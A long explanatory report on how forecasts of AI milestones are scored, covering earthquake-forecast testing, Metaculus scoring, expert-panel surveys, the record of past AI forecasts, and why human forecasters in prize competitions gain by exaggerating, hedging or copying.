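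The framework also allows a discount for near misses. If the scorer sets the discount distance at five benchmark points and the best model finishes at 68%, a false alarm about the 70% level gets two-fifths of the full penalty. Failing to predict that a model would reach 70% gets the same discount if the model finishes at 72%. By contrast, reviewers of AI predictions give half credit for a partial hit only to people who predicted an event. With a discount, the best announcement depends on how far the score might land from each threshold as well as on the probability of passing it, and the scorer should tell forecasters this in advance.

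### Earthquakes: when, where and how strong

An earthquake forecast resembles a milestone forecast more than a rain forecast does, because it covers a date, a place and a magnitude at once. Seismologists divide the map, the calendar and the magnitude scale into cells and state how many earthquakes they expect in each. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) runs experiments that compare such forecasts on earthquakes that happen after the models are submitted.

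*The EEPAS Model Revisited* (2025) describes the tests in the current software. A number test checks whether the total count of earthquakes fits the forecast, a spatial test checks their locations, a magnitude test checks their sizes, and a likelihood test checks everything together. For AI milestones, the first three would check how many were reached, at which labs and at what levels. These tests check whether a model is compatible with the data. Researchers use scoring rules such as the logarithmic and Brier scores to rank models against each other. For models that work by simulation, *EarthquakeNPP* (2024) follows a CSEP procedure in which the model produces 10,000 simulated earthquake sequences at the start of each day. This format would suit AI forecasters who simulate progress.

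One ranking method used in these experiments was the *parimutuel gambling score*, which is modelled on a betting pool and where higher is better. If *p* is a forecaster's probability and *p̄* is the average over all competitors, the forecaster wins *p*/*p̄* − 1 if an earthquake happens and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p̄*) − 1 if it doesn't. All competitors' winnings add up to zero. The score was attractive because it needs no reference model and is easy to use when forecasters skip some cells.

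Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, prove that the score is improper with three or more competitors. *A note on the ranking of earthquake forecasts* (2016) had already criticised it on mathematical grounds. The expected winnings of a forecaster who believes *q* are

(*p* − *p̄*)(*q* − *p̄*) / (*p̄*(1 − *p̄*))

and the forecaster's own report is part of *p̄*. Take a milestone that a forecaster thinks is 40% likely while two rivals both say 60%. The best report is 30%. With nine rivals at 60%, the best report is 0%, because a lone dissenter collects most of the pool when the milestone doesn't come. The more people compete, the more it pays to exaggerate one's disagreement with them.

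With only two competitors, the one closer to the truth wins on average. But experimenters also used the score to compare each of several models with a common reference, which brings the bias back. In an example from Serafini and colleagues, the true probability of an earthquake is 0.1% in each of 10,000 cells, so about ten should occur. The reference forecast is 0.5%, one model's forecast is the correct 0.1%, and another's is a third of that. The gambling score favours the correct model only if more than 24 earthquakes occur, which has a probability below 0.01%, and favours the other model if fewer than 9 occur, which has a probability of 33%.

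Proper scoring rules can also rank earthquake forecasts differently. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) compared five models for Italy on 8,993 map cells and 5,514 days, nearly 50 million cases. One model scored best under a rule equivalent to the logarithmic score and another under squared error, both by small margins. The easiest feature of CSEP to copy may be that it keeps every original forecast and the data, so that anyone can rerun the experiment later with better tests.

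### How much of this carries over?

Weather and earthquake researchers can learn from large samples in ways that AI forecasters can't. Using two years of rain forecasts, Taggart and colleagues calculated that the official forecasts would have scored 7% better if the Bureau had issued warnings at a probability of 34% instead of 25%. Nobody can tune an AI forecaster like this on milestones that happen only once. The climate also changes slowly enough for last year's correction to be useful this year. AI may change too quickly for that, so a forecaster who was too cautious in 2025 could be too bold in 2027.

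But the contrast is smaller than it looks from the raw counts. Finley's 2,803 forecasts contained 51 tornado cases, and one storm system can bring tornadoes to several districts on the same day. Each day, the Italian models forecast the next seven days, so a single earthquake falls within seven forecasts. And 78,713 rain forecasts, with more than 500 cases of heavy rain, were not enough to distinguish two systems that made quite different kinds of errors. A few dozen AI milestones probably won't distinguish forecasting systems any better.

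AI forecasters could get more cases by asking questions that repeat, such as the best score on each of twelve benchmarks at the end of every month. A year of this would produce 144 outcomes. But if the results for different benchmarks in the same month have a correlation of 0.5, the 144 outcomes give only as much information as about 22 independent ones. That is still more than the ten predictions a year that the State of AI Report makes, and forecasters would get scores every month. However, such questions are about small steps on existing benchmarks, while the people who most want AI forecasts usually ask about things that have never happened.

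## How do forecasting platforms score questions about AI?

The forecasting site Metaculus bases all its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It publishes the result on two scales, and higher is better on both. If a question resolves early, Metaculus counts the time after the resolution as zero.

### Baseline and Peer scores

The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, meaning a forecast that gives every option the same probability. If a question has *N* options and *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the option that came true, the formula on Metaculus' help page is

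Baseline = 100 × (ln *p* − ln(1/*N*)) / ln *N*

A perfect forecast therefore earns 100, and a forecast that gives every option the same probability earns 0. The site could ask about the running example as one multiple-choice question with five options. If lab A then reaches 70% first in the first half of 2027, the forecaster gets 100 × (ln 0.30 − ln 0.20) / ln 5 = +25. If lab B does so first, the score is −43. A forecaster who holds these beliefs expects a score of about +5.

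A flat forecast, which gives every option the same probability, is a weak baseline, and it gets weaker as the number of options grows. A question that crosses five labs with eight quarters has 41 options, counting "none of these". A forecaster who puts 30% on "none of these" would earn +68 if nobody reaches the milestone, mainly because the flat forecast gave that option a probability of only 1/41. In a note on its design choices, Metaculus acknowledges that the flat forecast is "pretty easy to beat" and says it wanted a score that users could reliably increase with effort.

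The Peer score replaces chance with the other forecasters on the same question:

Peer = 100 × (ln *p* − average of ln *p*ᵢ over the other forecasters)

Suppose three people answer the five-option question: the forecaster in the running example, the rival with the independent version, and the bold forecaster who put 0.90 on lab A in the first half and 0.025 on each of the other four options. Lab B then wins in the second half.

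| Forecaster | Probability given to lab B, second half | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.15 | +106 |
| Independent version | 0.107 | +56 |
| Bold forecaster | 0.025 | −162 |

Peer scores on a question add up to zero. The average the site subtracts excludes the forecaster's own report, so a forecaster still does best by reporting honestly. But the score depends on who else takes part. The independent version gets +56 here because the bold forecaster did so badly, and it would get −34 against the running example alone.

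### Dates, updates and correlated questions

For a question about a date, the forecaster draws a probability density over a range of dates, scaled so that a flat forecast has a height of 1. The Baseline score is 100 × (ln *f* − ln *b*) / 2, where *f* is the height of the density at the true date. The value of *b* is 1 if the date can't fall outside the range, 0.95 if it can fall outside at one end, and 0.9 if it can fall outside at both ends. Suppose the range is the year 2027 and the milestone may come later. The running example puts a probability of 0.40 on the first half of the range, which is a height of 0.8. A milestone in March therefore scores 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.95) / 2 = −9.

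If the date falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast as an answer to a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the date be after the end of the range?" For that question, only the 0.30 probability that the forecaster put on later dates counts. This is the censored logarithmic score with the end of the range as the evaluation date. The question writer chooses the range and therefore decides how much of a long-range forecast can be scored.

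The site also adds a flat density of 0.01 to every forecast of a date or number, so a forecaster who ruled out the month in which a milestone arrives gets a Baseline score of about −230 instead of minus infinity. The site limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which makes the worst possible Baseline score −897. Someone who dismissed an early breakthrough can therefore lose almost four times as many points on "Will it happen by June?" as on "When will it happen?"

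Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open. A forecast stands until its author changes it, and the time before the first forecast counts as zero. The average therefore reflects both foresight and diligence in updating. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves "yes" at the end. One person forecasts 70% on the first day, never changes it, and scores +49. Another starts at 30%, moves to 97% when a strong new model comes out on day 20, and scores +62. A *spot score* counts only the forecast standing at one moment, normally when the site first reveals the community's forecast. If that moment comes on day 3, the first person's spot score is +49 and the second's is −74. The spot score is the better measure of who saw a milestone coming.

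Metaculus acknowledges in its note that people may get poor scores because they didn't have time to update their forecasts, not because their judgement was bad.

In tournaments, Metaculus typically changes a question's weight when it is highly correlated with others, especially in a group of related questions. Its help page gives no formula, but organisers could reasonably base the weights on how many independent questions would provide the same information. For example, ten questions whose score differences have a correlation of 0.2 provide about as much information as 3.6 independent ones, so each could get a weight of 0.36, as long as the organisers set it before they know the results.

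### Why Metaculus gives no credit for near misses

A *local* score depends only on the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A *global* score, such as the CRPS, depends on the whole forecast and rewards closeness to the outcome. Metaculus considered both when it revised its scoring system. According to its note, global scores are more complex, and many users found them unintuitive for forecasts with two peaks. Many users also found it odd that local scores ignore closeness. Users were fairly evenly split in a survey, and Metaculus kept its local score.

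Metaculus uses a logarithmic score rather than the Brier score because it wants to forecast consequential events that seem unlikely, and the logarithmic score distinguishes much more sharply among forecasts below 10% or among those above 90%. That suits AI milestones, where the worst errors have been low probabilities given to events that then happened.

An earlier Metaculus analysis of AI questions provides some evidence on local and global scores. It compared a median of users' forecasts that favoured recent ones with a method that gave more weight to users with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards the extremes. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, the two had nearly the same CRPS, at 0.096 for the median and 0.103 for the other method (lower is better). The logarithmic score favoured the median more clearly. In a comment below the analysis, someone replying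 for Metaculus explained that the forecasts were overconfident on some questions and that pushing them further made this worse, which the logarithmic score penalises more heavily than CRPS does. They added that local scores have better theoretical properties but "in practice they likely add noise".

### One milestone, several questions

In spring 2026, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute answered two separate questions about METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the median forecasts. Superforecasters are people with very accurate records in past forecasting tournaments.

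| | Best time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Year when a model first manages eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The first column gives forecasts of the level reached by a fixed date, and the second gives forecasts of the date a fixed level is reached. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began in April, and the experts' median for December is 3.4 hours, a little over one doubling in eight months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes a little over one more doubling, but the experts' median for that is three to four years, which implies a sudden slowdown. The panelists answered the two questions separately, and the medians can come from different people, so the published medians don't show whether any single expert expects this slowdown. The post doesn't report a question about which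 company's model will reach eight hours first.

Splitting a milestone this way also hides the dependence between its parts. The running example and its independent version get the same Baseline and Peer scores on separate questions about the date and the company, however many milestones the platform asks about.

### Putting the parts back together

A platform can distinguish these two forecasters by also asking whether lab A will be first to 70% by the end of June. The running example gives this a probability of 0.30, and the independent version gives it 0.257. With the date and company totals fixed, this probability determines all five cells. But scoring this question alone would take about 2,700 milestones to show that the running example is better, compared with about 1,350 for the best single cell (lab B in the first half) and about 520 for the logarithmic score on all five cells.

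A multiple-choice question can list every combination of company and date, plus an option for any other outcome, and score forecasts on all of them. Two labs and two periods give five options, which is manageable, but five labs and eight quarters give 41, which is probably too many for most people.

Conditional questions split the crossed question into smaller pieces. The platform asks for the date, then asks "If a lab reaches 70% in the first half, which one will it be?" and the same for the second half. It cancels any question whose condition doesn't come true. The running example gives lab A a 75% chance in the first half and 50% in the second, while the independent version gives it 64% in both. If lab B wins in the second half, the two forecasts tie on the date, and the running example gets a Peer score of 100 × ln(0.50/0.357) = +34 on the company question, the same as it would have gotten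 on the crossed question. Because logarithms of successive probabilities add up, Peer scores on the pieces add up at any given moment to the Peer score on the whole, provided the same people answer every piece. Baseline scores don't, because dividing by ln *N* makes the same logarithmic loss count 1.6 times as much on a question with two options as on one with three.

Platforms rarely ask conditional questions. Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets avoid them because the markets have to refund everyone when the condition fails and because the questions attract few customers. AI forecasting systems can answer any number of conditional questions with little effort, but when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected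 gradual improvement.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its own panel for conditional forecasts. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes a survey from June and July 2026 in which panelists gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. At most one of these forecasts can be scored, because progress can't be both slow and rapid.

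On prediction markets, a typical contract pays one dollar if a named company wins. A trader who gives lab A a 45% chance buys below 45 cents and sells above, so a single trade shows only whether the trader's probability is above or below the price. The market on which company has the best model at the end of 2026 also differs from the running example because it settles on the ranking at a single moment, and a lab that was first to 70% in March may have lost the lead by then. Even a series of such contracts for different dates would not give a joint forecast. If lab A trades at 50 cents for both the end of June and the end of December, the chance that it leads on both dates could be anything from 0 to 50%.

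The economist Robin Hanson's *logarithmic market scoring rule* runs one market on all the combinations. A sponsor posts a starting probability for each cell, and anyone may change the whole set. A trader who moves the probabilities from *p* to *r* receives, when cell *i* comes true,

*b* × ln(*r*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

and pays that amount if it is negative. The constant *b* sets the size of the stakes. The payment is the difference between two logarithmic scores, and the trader can't affect the earlier one, so someone who trades once does best by moving the market to what they believe.

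Suppose *b* is $100, the market's probabilities match the independent version, and a trader moves them to those in the running example. The trader gains $34 if lab B wins in the second half or $15 if lab A wins in the first, and loses $36 if lab B wins in the first half or $25 if lab A wins in the second. If the trader is right about the probabilities, the average profit is $2.34, which is too little for most people to research how date and company depend on each other.

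If the market starts with equal probabilities, the sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln *N*, which is $161 for five cells and $716 for the 1,287 combinations of dates that five levels and eight quarters allow. Covering many more outcomes therefore costs the sponsor little. It is harder to find enough traders with opinions about individual cells.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

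*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute's panel works. At least one of the first three monthly surveys was completed by 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. Each survey has five or six questions and took the median expert 44 minutes. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, with extra prizes for accuracy.

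The scoring depends on the type of question:

- Panelists give a probability for an event, and the Brier score applies.
- For a quantity such as a benchmark score, they usually give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The loss for each is the same quantile loss that works for dates.
- For a single best estimate, the loss is the squared error.

All three rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Murphy and colleagues warn that prizes for the top performers can undo this incentive. They also rescale scores so that hard questions and large units don't dominate, but they leave the exact method for a later publication.

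Panelists can give three percentiles quickly, but these leave out the tails. Two panelists can give the same three percentiles even if one thinks a sudden breakthrough has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has a 1% chance. To get a full distribution, the researchers fit a smooth curve through the three points, and they say the results may be less reliable outside the middle half. Many of the forecasts people care most about fall outside that range.

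Some questions have no outside answer, so the panel will supply one. In 2030 its members will say whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid, and panelists now predict what percentage will choose each. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid", and the 2025 paper presented this as a 23% chance of a rapid world. But someone could also answer 23% because they are certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". If 90% of the panel chose "rapid" in 2030, the two readings would score very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to the paper's framing, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

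The panel's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) needs similar care. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under the panel's strict definition. *If* that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date by which AGI is as likely as not falls in the late 2050s. The often-quoted 2050 leaves out the 20% who, in effect, say "not this century". (This multiplies one median by another, so it is only approximate.)

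Panelists' average forecasts of AI's effect on society in 2040, rated on a scale from 5 to 10, have also risen. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89. Scoring the 2025 answers against the 2026 ones would be a poor way to measure their accuracy, because both are forecasts.

### How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

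The earlier Metaculus analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions about AI and 88 on dates and quantities. It responded to a claim that the site's forecasts on AI were close to chance. On the yes-or-no questions, the community's Brier score was 0.207, against 0.25 for always saying 50%, which is a skill score of 17%. The method that favoured forecasters with good records scored 0.182, a skill score of 27%. On dates and quantities, the community's CRPS was 0.096, against 0.172 for a flat forecast, a skill score of 44%. Forecasters therefore knew something, but a flat forecast is the weakest reference available, and Metaculus was evaluating its own forecasts. Metaculus also simulated a perfectly calibrated community on the 64 questions and found that such a community would score worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

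The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022. Its later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that two groups had assigned to the results AI models actually reached on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
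| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The logarithmic losses add up to 3.76 for the experts and 6.61 for the superforecasters. If the three benchmarks were independent, the outcomes would be 17 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same general progress in language models raised all three scores, so they weren't independent, and the evidence is closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones.

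The newest comparison, from October 2026, is by Todd, who joined the institute's panel in August 2025. Todd checked the institute's forecasts and others against events and found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters most of all.

- On METR's benchmark, most forecasters expected about three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026. Models reached that in April.
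- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it was $100 billion by July.
- Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.
- On FrontierMath, the best score was 94% by September 2026. In 2025 the panel's median expert had forecast 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public 50%.

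Todd applies no scoring rule, but the FrontierMath forecasts can already be scored provisionally. The question asks for the highest score reached by a date, so if the 94% score stands, the final answer will be at least 94%. The quantile loss for a median forecast is half the distance between the median and the outcome, so the loss is at least 9.5 points for the experts and 22 for the public. Todd's own median was 97%, so its loss can't exceed 1.5 points. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in 2026, after the panelists had answered, which complicates these scores.

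Checking forecasts before their questions close also makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. In October 2026, a forecast of the best score by December can already have proved too low but not yet too high. Todd notes that one such forecast, a personal estimate of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of the year, may prove too optimistic. The misses on FrontierMath and METR's benchmark are too large for this bias to explain, and the work-tasks question had already closed. But a fair tally has to wait until the slow questions resolve too. Some forecasts were accurate, including the public survey for 2025, which had FrontierMath almost exactly right, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

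Mathematics produced the largest errors. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Todd put 7% on it happening by December 2027. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. In September OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, so questions about it may stay open. If they resolve "yes" on this proof, a forecast of 5% has a Brier score of 0.90 and a logarithmic loss of 3.00. The institute's median expert had said 60% by 2040, which would score much better, at 0.16 and 0.51, but that forecast has a deadline fourteen years later. Only the same experts' answers for nearer dates could show whether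 they expected a solution so soon.

Alexander calls AI an anomaly because AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet both groups keep underestimating AI. Some experts deny that there is a problem, and they have a point to the extent that these misses are linked. One jump in mathematical ability can raise FrontierMath scores and lead to solutions to open problems in the same year, and a well-calibrated forecaster should occasionally see a 5% event happen. But errors in the same direction in 2022, 2025 and 2026 are harder to explain as a single unlikely event.

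Forecasts of AGI have no comparable record. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that the field "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". Language models did the primary drafting, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it, so the report deserves some caution as an independent judgement. It is almost certainly right on this point, since nobody can check whether events given a 25% chance by 2039 happen a quarter of the time. Sarma and colleagues suggest more tournaments on intermediate milestones, which would produce outcomes sooner. However, Metaculus warned in its analysis that a good record across AI questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

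## Why can a proper rule still reward a dishonest forecast?

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast gets the best expected score. But most forecasters compete for a place on a leaderboard, a share of a prize or a reputation, and the forecast with the best expected score often isn't the one most likely to win. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that organisers rarely pay forecasters according to their proper scores outside experiments. One large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to pay out. Netflix, for instance, offered $1 million to the team that best predicted how its users would rate films.

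### Exaggerating to win

The forecaster in the running example believes there is a 0.70 chance that some lab will reach 70% in 2027. Suppose a rival says 0.80, and the prize goes to whoever has the lower Brier score. If the forecaster honestly reports 0.70, they win only if no lab reaches 70%, which by their own estimate has a 30% chance. Saying 0.81 instead raises their chance of winning to 70%, because they then win if a lab does reach it. The exaggeration raises their expected Brier score only from 0.210 to 0.222.

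*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models this kind of contest between two forecasters who each want a good proper score but also a bonus for beating the other. It shows that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe. Well-calibrated forecasters can therefore look overconfident to anyone who assumes their reports are honest, although a reader who knows about the competition can correct for it.

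In a contest with a single question, the best forecaster may have no chance of winning with an honest forecast. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%, and Alice forecasts 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can win only by forecasting above 90% or below 10%.

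Forecasters who all agree can still gain by misreporting in a contest. If three forecasters believe 0.70 and report it, each wins a third of the time, but if one reports 0.71 instead, that forecaster wins 70% of the time. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds dishonest reporting in contests over several events even when all the forecasters share the same belief and know that they do.

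Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, runs a yearly contest to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told the site that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

### Hedging when ahead

Adding more questions to a contest doesn't always remove this problem, although many people in the field assume that enough of them will. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*. In their example, the dishonesty goes the other way, because the best forecaster, when far ahead, can improve their chance of winning by moving their probabilities towards everyone else's.

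Suppose an expert knows that each of 12 independent milestones has a 90% chance of happening, while the rivals know nothing and forecast 50% for each. Each rival's total Brier loss is 3.00 whatever happens. The expert can honestly report 90% or report 70%, which is halfway to the rivals' forecast.

| | Expert says 90% | Expert says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total loss | 1.08 | 1.56 |
| Expected lead over the rivals | 1.92 | 1.44 |
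| Standard deviation of the total | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Lead in standard deviations | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Chance of winning | 97.4% | 99.6% |

Hedging reduces the expert's expected lead by a quarter but halves the variation in their total, because each surprise now hurts their score less. An honest expert loses the contest if more than 30% of the milestones go the unexpected way, while a hedging expert loses only if more than 40% do. A forecaster who is behind needs a lucky result, so they gain from exaggerating, which makes their total more variable. Monroe and colleagues compare this to basketball, where a losing team tries more long shots and the leading team runs down the clock.

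Adding milestones doesn't remove the incentive to hedge, because the lead from hedging, measured in standard deviations, is always 1.5 times the lead from honest reporting. In one of the paper's cases, with probabilities of 90% and at least 32 events, reporting 70% each time beats any set of reports within about 0.04 of the honest ones, as long as the rivals also report close to their beliefs.

But the gain from misreporting becomes tiny. With 32 milestones, it raises the expert's chance of winning from 99.92% to 99.9995%, and few people would bother for that. Still, the result shows that a long list of questions can't guarantee honest forecasts.

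The same paper also finds that two contestants stay roughly honest if each thinks they have a reasonable chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%, and they are uncertain enough about each other's reports and the outcomes. Their chance of winning then rises almost in a straight line with their score, so improving their score also improves their chance of winning. With more than two good forecasters, each has to beat the best of the rest, which probably brings exaggeration back. The researchers suggest showing contestants less of the leaderboard, since forecasters deviate most from honest reports when they know they are far ahead or far behind. They also conjecture that the highest total still usually identifies the best forecaster when there are many events, even if the published probabilities are distorted.

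### Simulated tournaments

Sempere and Lawsen measured the incentive to misreport in simulated tournaments with five questions about quantities. One player knew the exact probability distribution behind every answer, and 30 others estimated it with errors. When reporting honestly, the perfect forecaster reached the top three only 13.5% of the time, barely more than the 9.7% expected of an average player, so the rankings depended mostly on luck.

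Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. The best distortion of a single forecast moved its centre by 50 units, on questions whose answers had a typical spread of about 20. The gains are probably a little too high, because the two researchers tried many distortions, each in 5,000 simulated tournaments, and reported the best. They found that the incentive to distort a single question was much smaller after about ten questions.

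Other simulations in the same paper are less reassuring about longer contests. In one, 35 players forecast ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100% reached the top five most often. Unskilled forecasters came next, and skilled forecasters who reported honestly came last. In a tournament with 30 questions and 100 players, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some groups with off-centre forecasts did so about 15% of the time.

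### Skipping, copying and keeping quiet

Forecasters can also raise their rank without misreporting anything, by choosing which questions to answer. If a site ranks people by their average Brier score, someone with an average of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. The expected loss on such a question is more than 0.16, so answering it would be expected to make their average worse. In the running example, they should skip the question of whether any lab will reach 70% in the first half of 2027.

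Ranking people by their average advantage over the crowd can discourage good forecasters from answering some questions. Good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by at least 0.05, according to Sempere and Lawsen. Suppose the crowd gives an AI breakthrough a 5% chance and a good forecaster correctly believes the chance is 20%. The forecaster's expected advantage is (0.20 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, so answering would lower their average. They have a reason to skip the question even though the crowd's probability is only a quarter of the correct one.

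Adding up the scores instead of averaging them removes this incentive but rewards copying the crowd. Suppose two people give a milestone 20% and 60%, and a third, who knows nothing about it, reports the average of 40%. If the milestone is reached, the copier's Brier loss is 0.36 and the others average 0.40. If it isn't, the copier's loss is 0.16 and the others average 0.20. The copier's loss is 0.04 lower either way because the Brier loss is convex, so the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average loss. Copying also works with Metaculus' Peer score, where the copier would get about +14 points if the milestone is reached and +6 if it isn't.

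An earlier Metaculus points system sometimes gave forecasters points whatever they answered. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, someone who spent a second each on a thousand questions could outscore someone who spent an hour on one. Metaculus's founder, Anthony Aguirre, replied that the rule attracted more predictions. Forecasters who copy the crowd's probability don't change it, but they make the crowd look more certain than it is. Sempere and Lawsen add that copies make the crowd's forecast slow to change, because new information has to outweigh many old copies that forecasters rarely update.

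Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of Metaculus' ten highest-ranked users had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they forecast. That is weak evidence by itself, since writing comments takes time, but one top-ten forecaster told them "it's better for me not to share". Metaculus required participants in a $50,000 tournament on AI progress to publish at least three comments after little activity in the first round.

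People can also profit by spreading false information. In 2017 a dubious poll showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, and the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. A fake leak of a benchmark score could probably move the price in a market on an AI milestone in the same way.

### Prizes that keep forecasters honest, and their cost

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always make honesty strictly best if its forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. A set of yes-or-no questions has only finitely many outcomes, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports. Some changes to a report therefore can't affect the chance of winning. Their remedy is a lottery in which a better score buys a better chance. For a single milestone, forecaster *i* wins with probability

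1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*R*ᵢ − average *R* of the others)

where *n* is the number of forecasters and *R* is 1 minus the Brier loss. The forecaster's own report affects only *R*ᵢ, so the best report is the honest one. Suppose three people give a milestone 70%, 80% and 50%, and it is reached. Their chances of winning the prize are 35%, 38% and 27%, so the best forecast earns only a small advantage.

With several milestones, the organiser can run the lottery in two ways. One is to draw a single milestone at random and hold the lottery on that. This keeps forecasters honest even if the milestones are correlated, but nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, or 2% with a hundred forecasters. The other is to hold a lottery on every milestone and give the prize to whoever wins the most. Over many milestones this finds the best forecaster, but it guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the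 milestones are independent, which they rarely are in AI. Both versions work for joint forecasts of date and company. Neither can use the logarithmic score, because the score has to stay between fixed limits.

Frongillo and colleagues propose a smoother method, which they call *regularised*. Each forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to exp(η × total score), where the organiser chooses η. If η is small, one answer barely changes anyone's chances, and forecasters do best by reporting within 4η of what they believe. A smaller η brings their best reports closer to their beliefs but makes the choice of winner more random.

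For each method, the paper's formulas give a number of independent milestones that is guaranteed to be enough. In the table, "enough" means a 95% chance that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. Accuracy is 1 minus the average squared distance between a forecaster's probabilities and the true ones.

| How the organiser picks the winner | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
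| Highest total, if everyone were honest | 1,060 | 1,520 |
| A lottery on each milestone | 29,600 | 444,000 |
| Regularised method | 120,000 | 166,000 |

These are safe upper limits, and far fewer milestones would probably be enough. But the last row uses η = 0.0025, which keeps reports within 0.01 of people's beliefs. With that η and 30 AI milestones, a forecaster who was certain and right every time would have only a 52% chance of winning the prize against one who was certain and wrong every time.

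Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that, to their knowledge, no meaningful competition has used either method, partly because organisers dislike random winners. Their own mechanism has no random element and scores each forecaster against the combination of the other forecasters' predictions that best fits the outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% isn't punished for bad luck. On real forecasting data, this predicted people's later performance better than ordinary scoring did. However, the researchers couldn't analyse its incentives directly, and their theory assumes that forecasters' errors are independent. Forecasters of AI have tended to make the same error of underestimating progress, so scoring them against each other could reward that error and penalise the few who avoided it.

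As a simpler compromise, Metaculus ranks tournament forecasters by the sum of their Peer scores and pays prizes in proportion to the square of that sum. Under the old system, one person sometimes won more than 90% of the money, which discouraged everyone behind them, according to Metaculus' *Introducing simpler fairer tournament scores*. Metaculus' *New tournament scoring trade offs decisions* describes how the site also considered basing prizes on an exponential of the sum, but with many questions that would have given all the money to one person.

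Squaring the sum still rewards variance, because the expected square of a total equals the square of its expected value plus its variance. Suppose a forecaster believes a milestone is 40% likely, everyone else says 20%, and the prize pool relative to everyone's totals stays about the same. With 200 points from earlier questions, the forecaster gets the largest expected prize by saying 63%. With 500 points the best report is 46%, and with 2,000 it is 41%. So the distortion is serious in a short tournament or early in a long one, and nearly disappears later in a long one.

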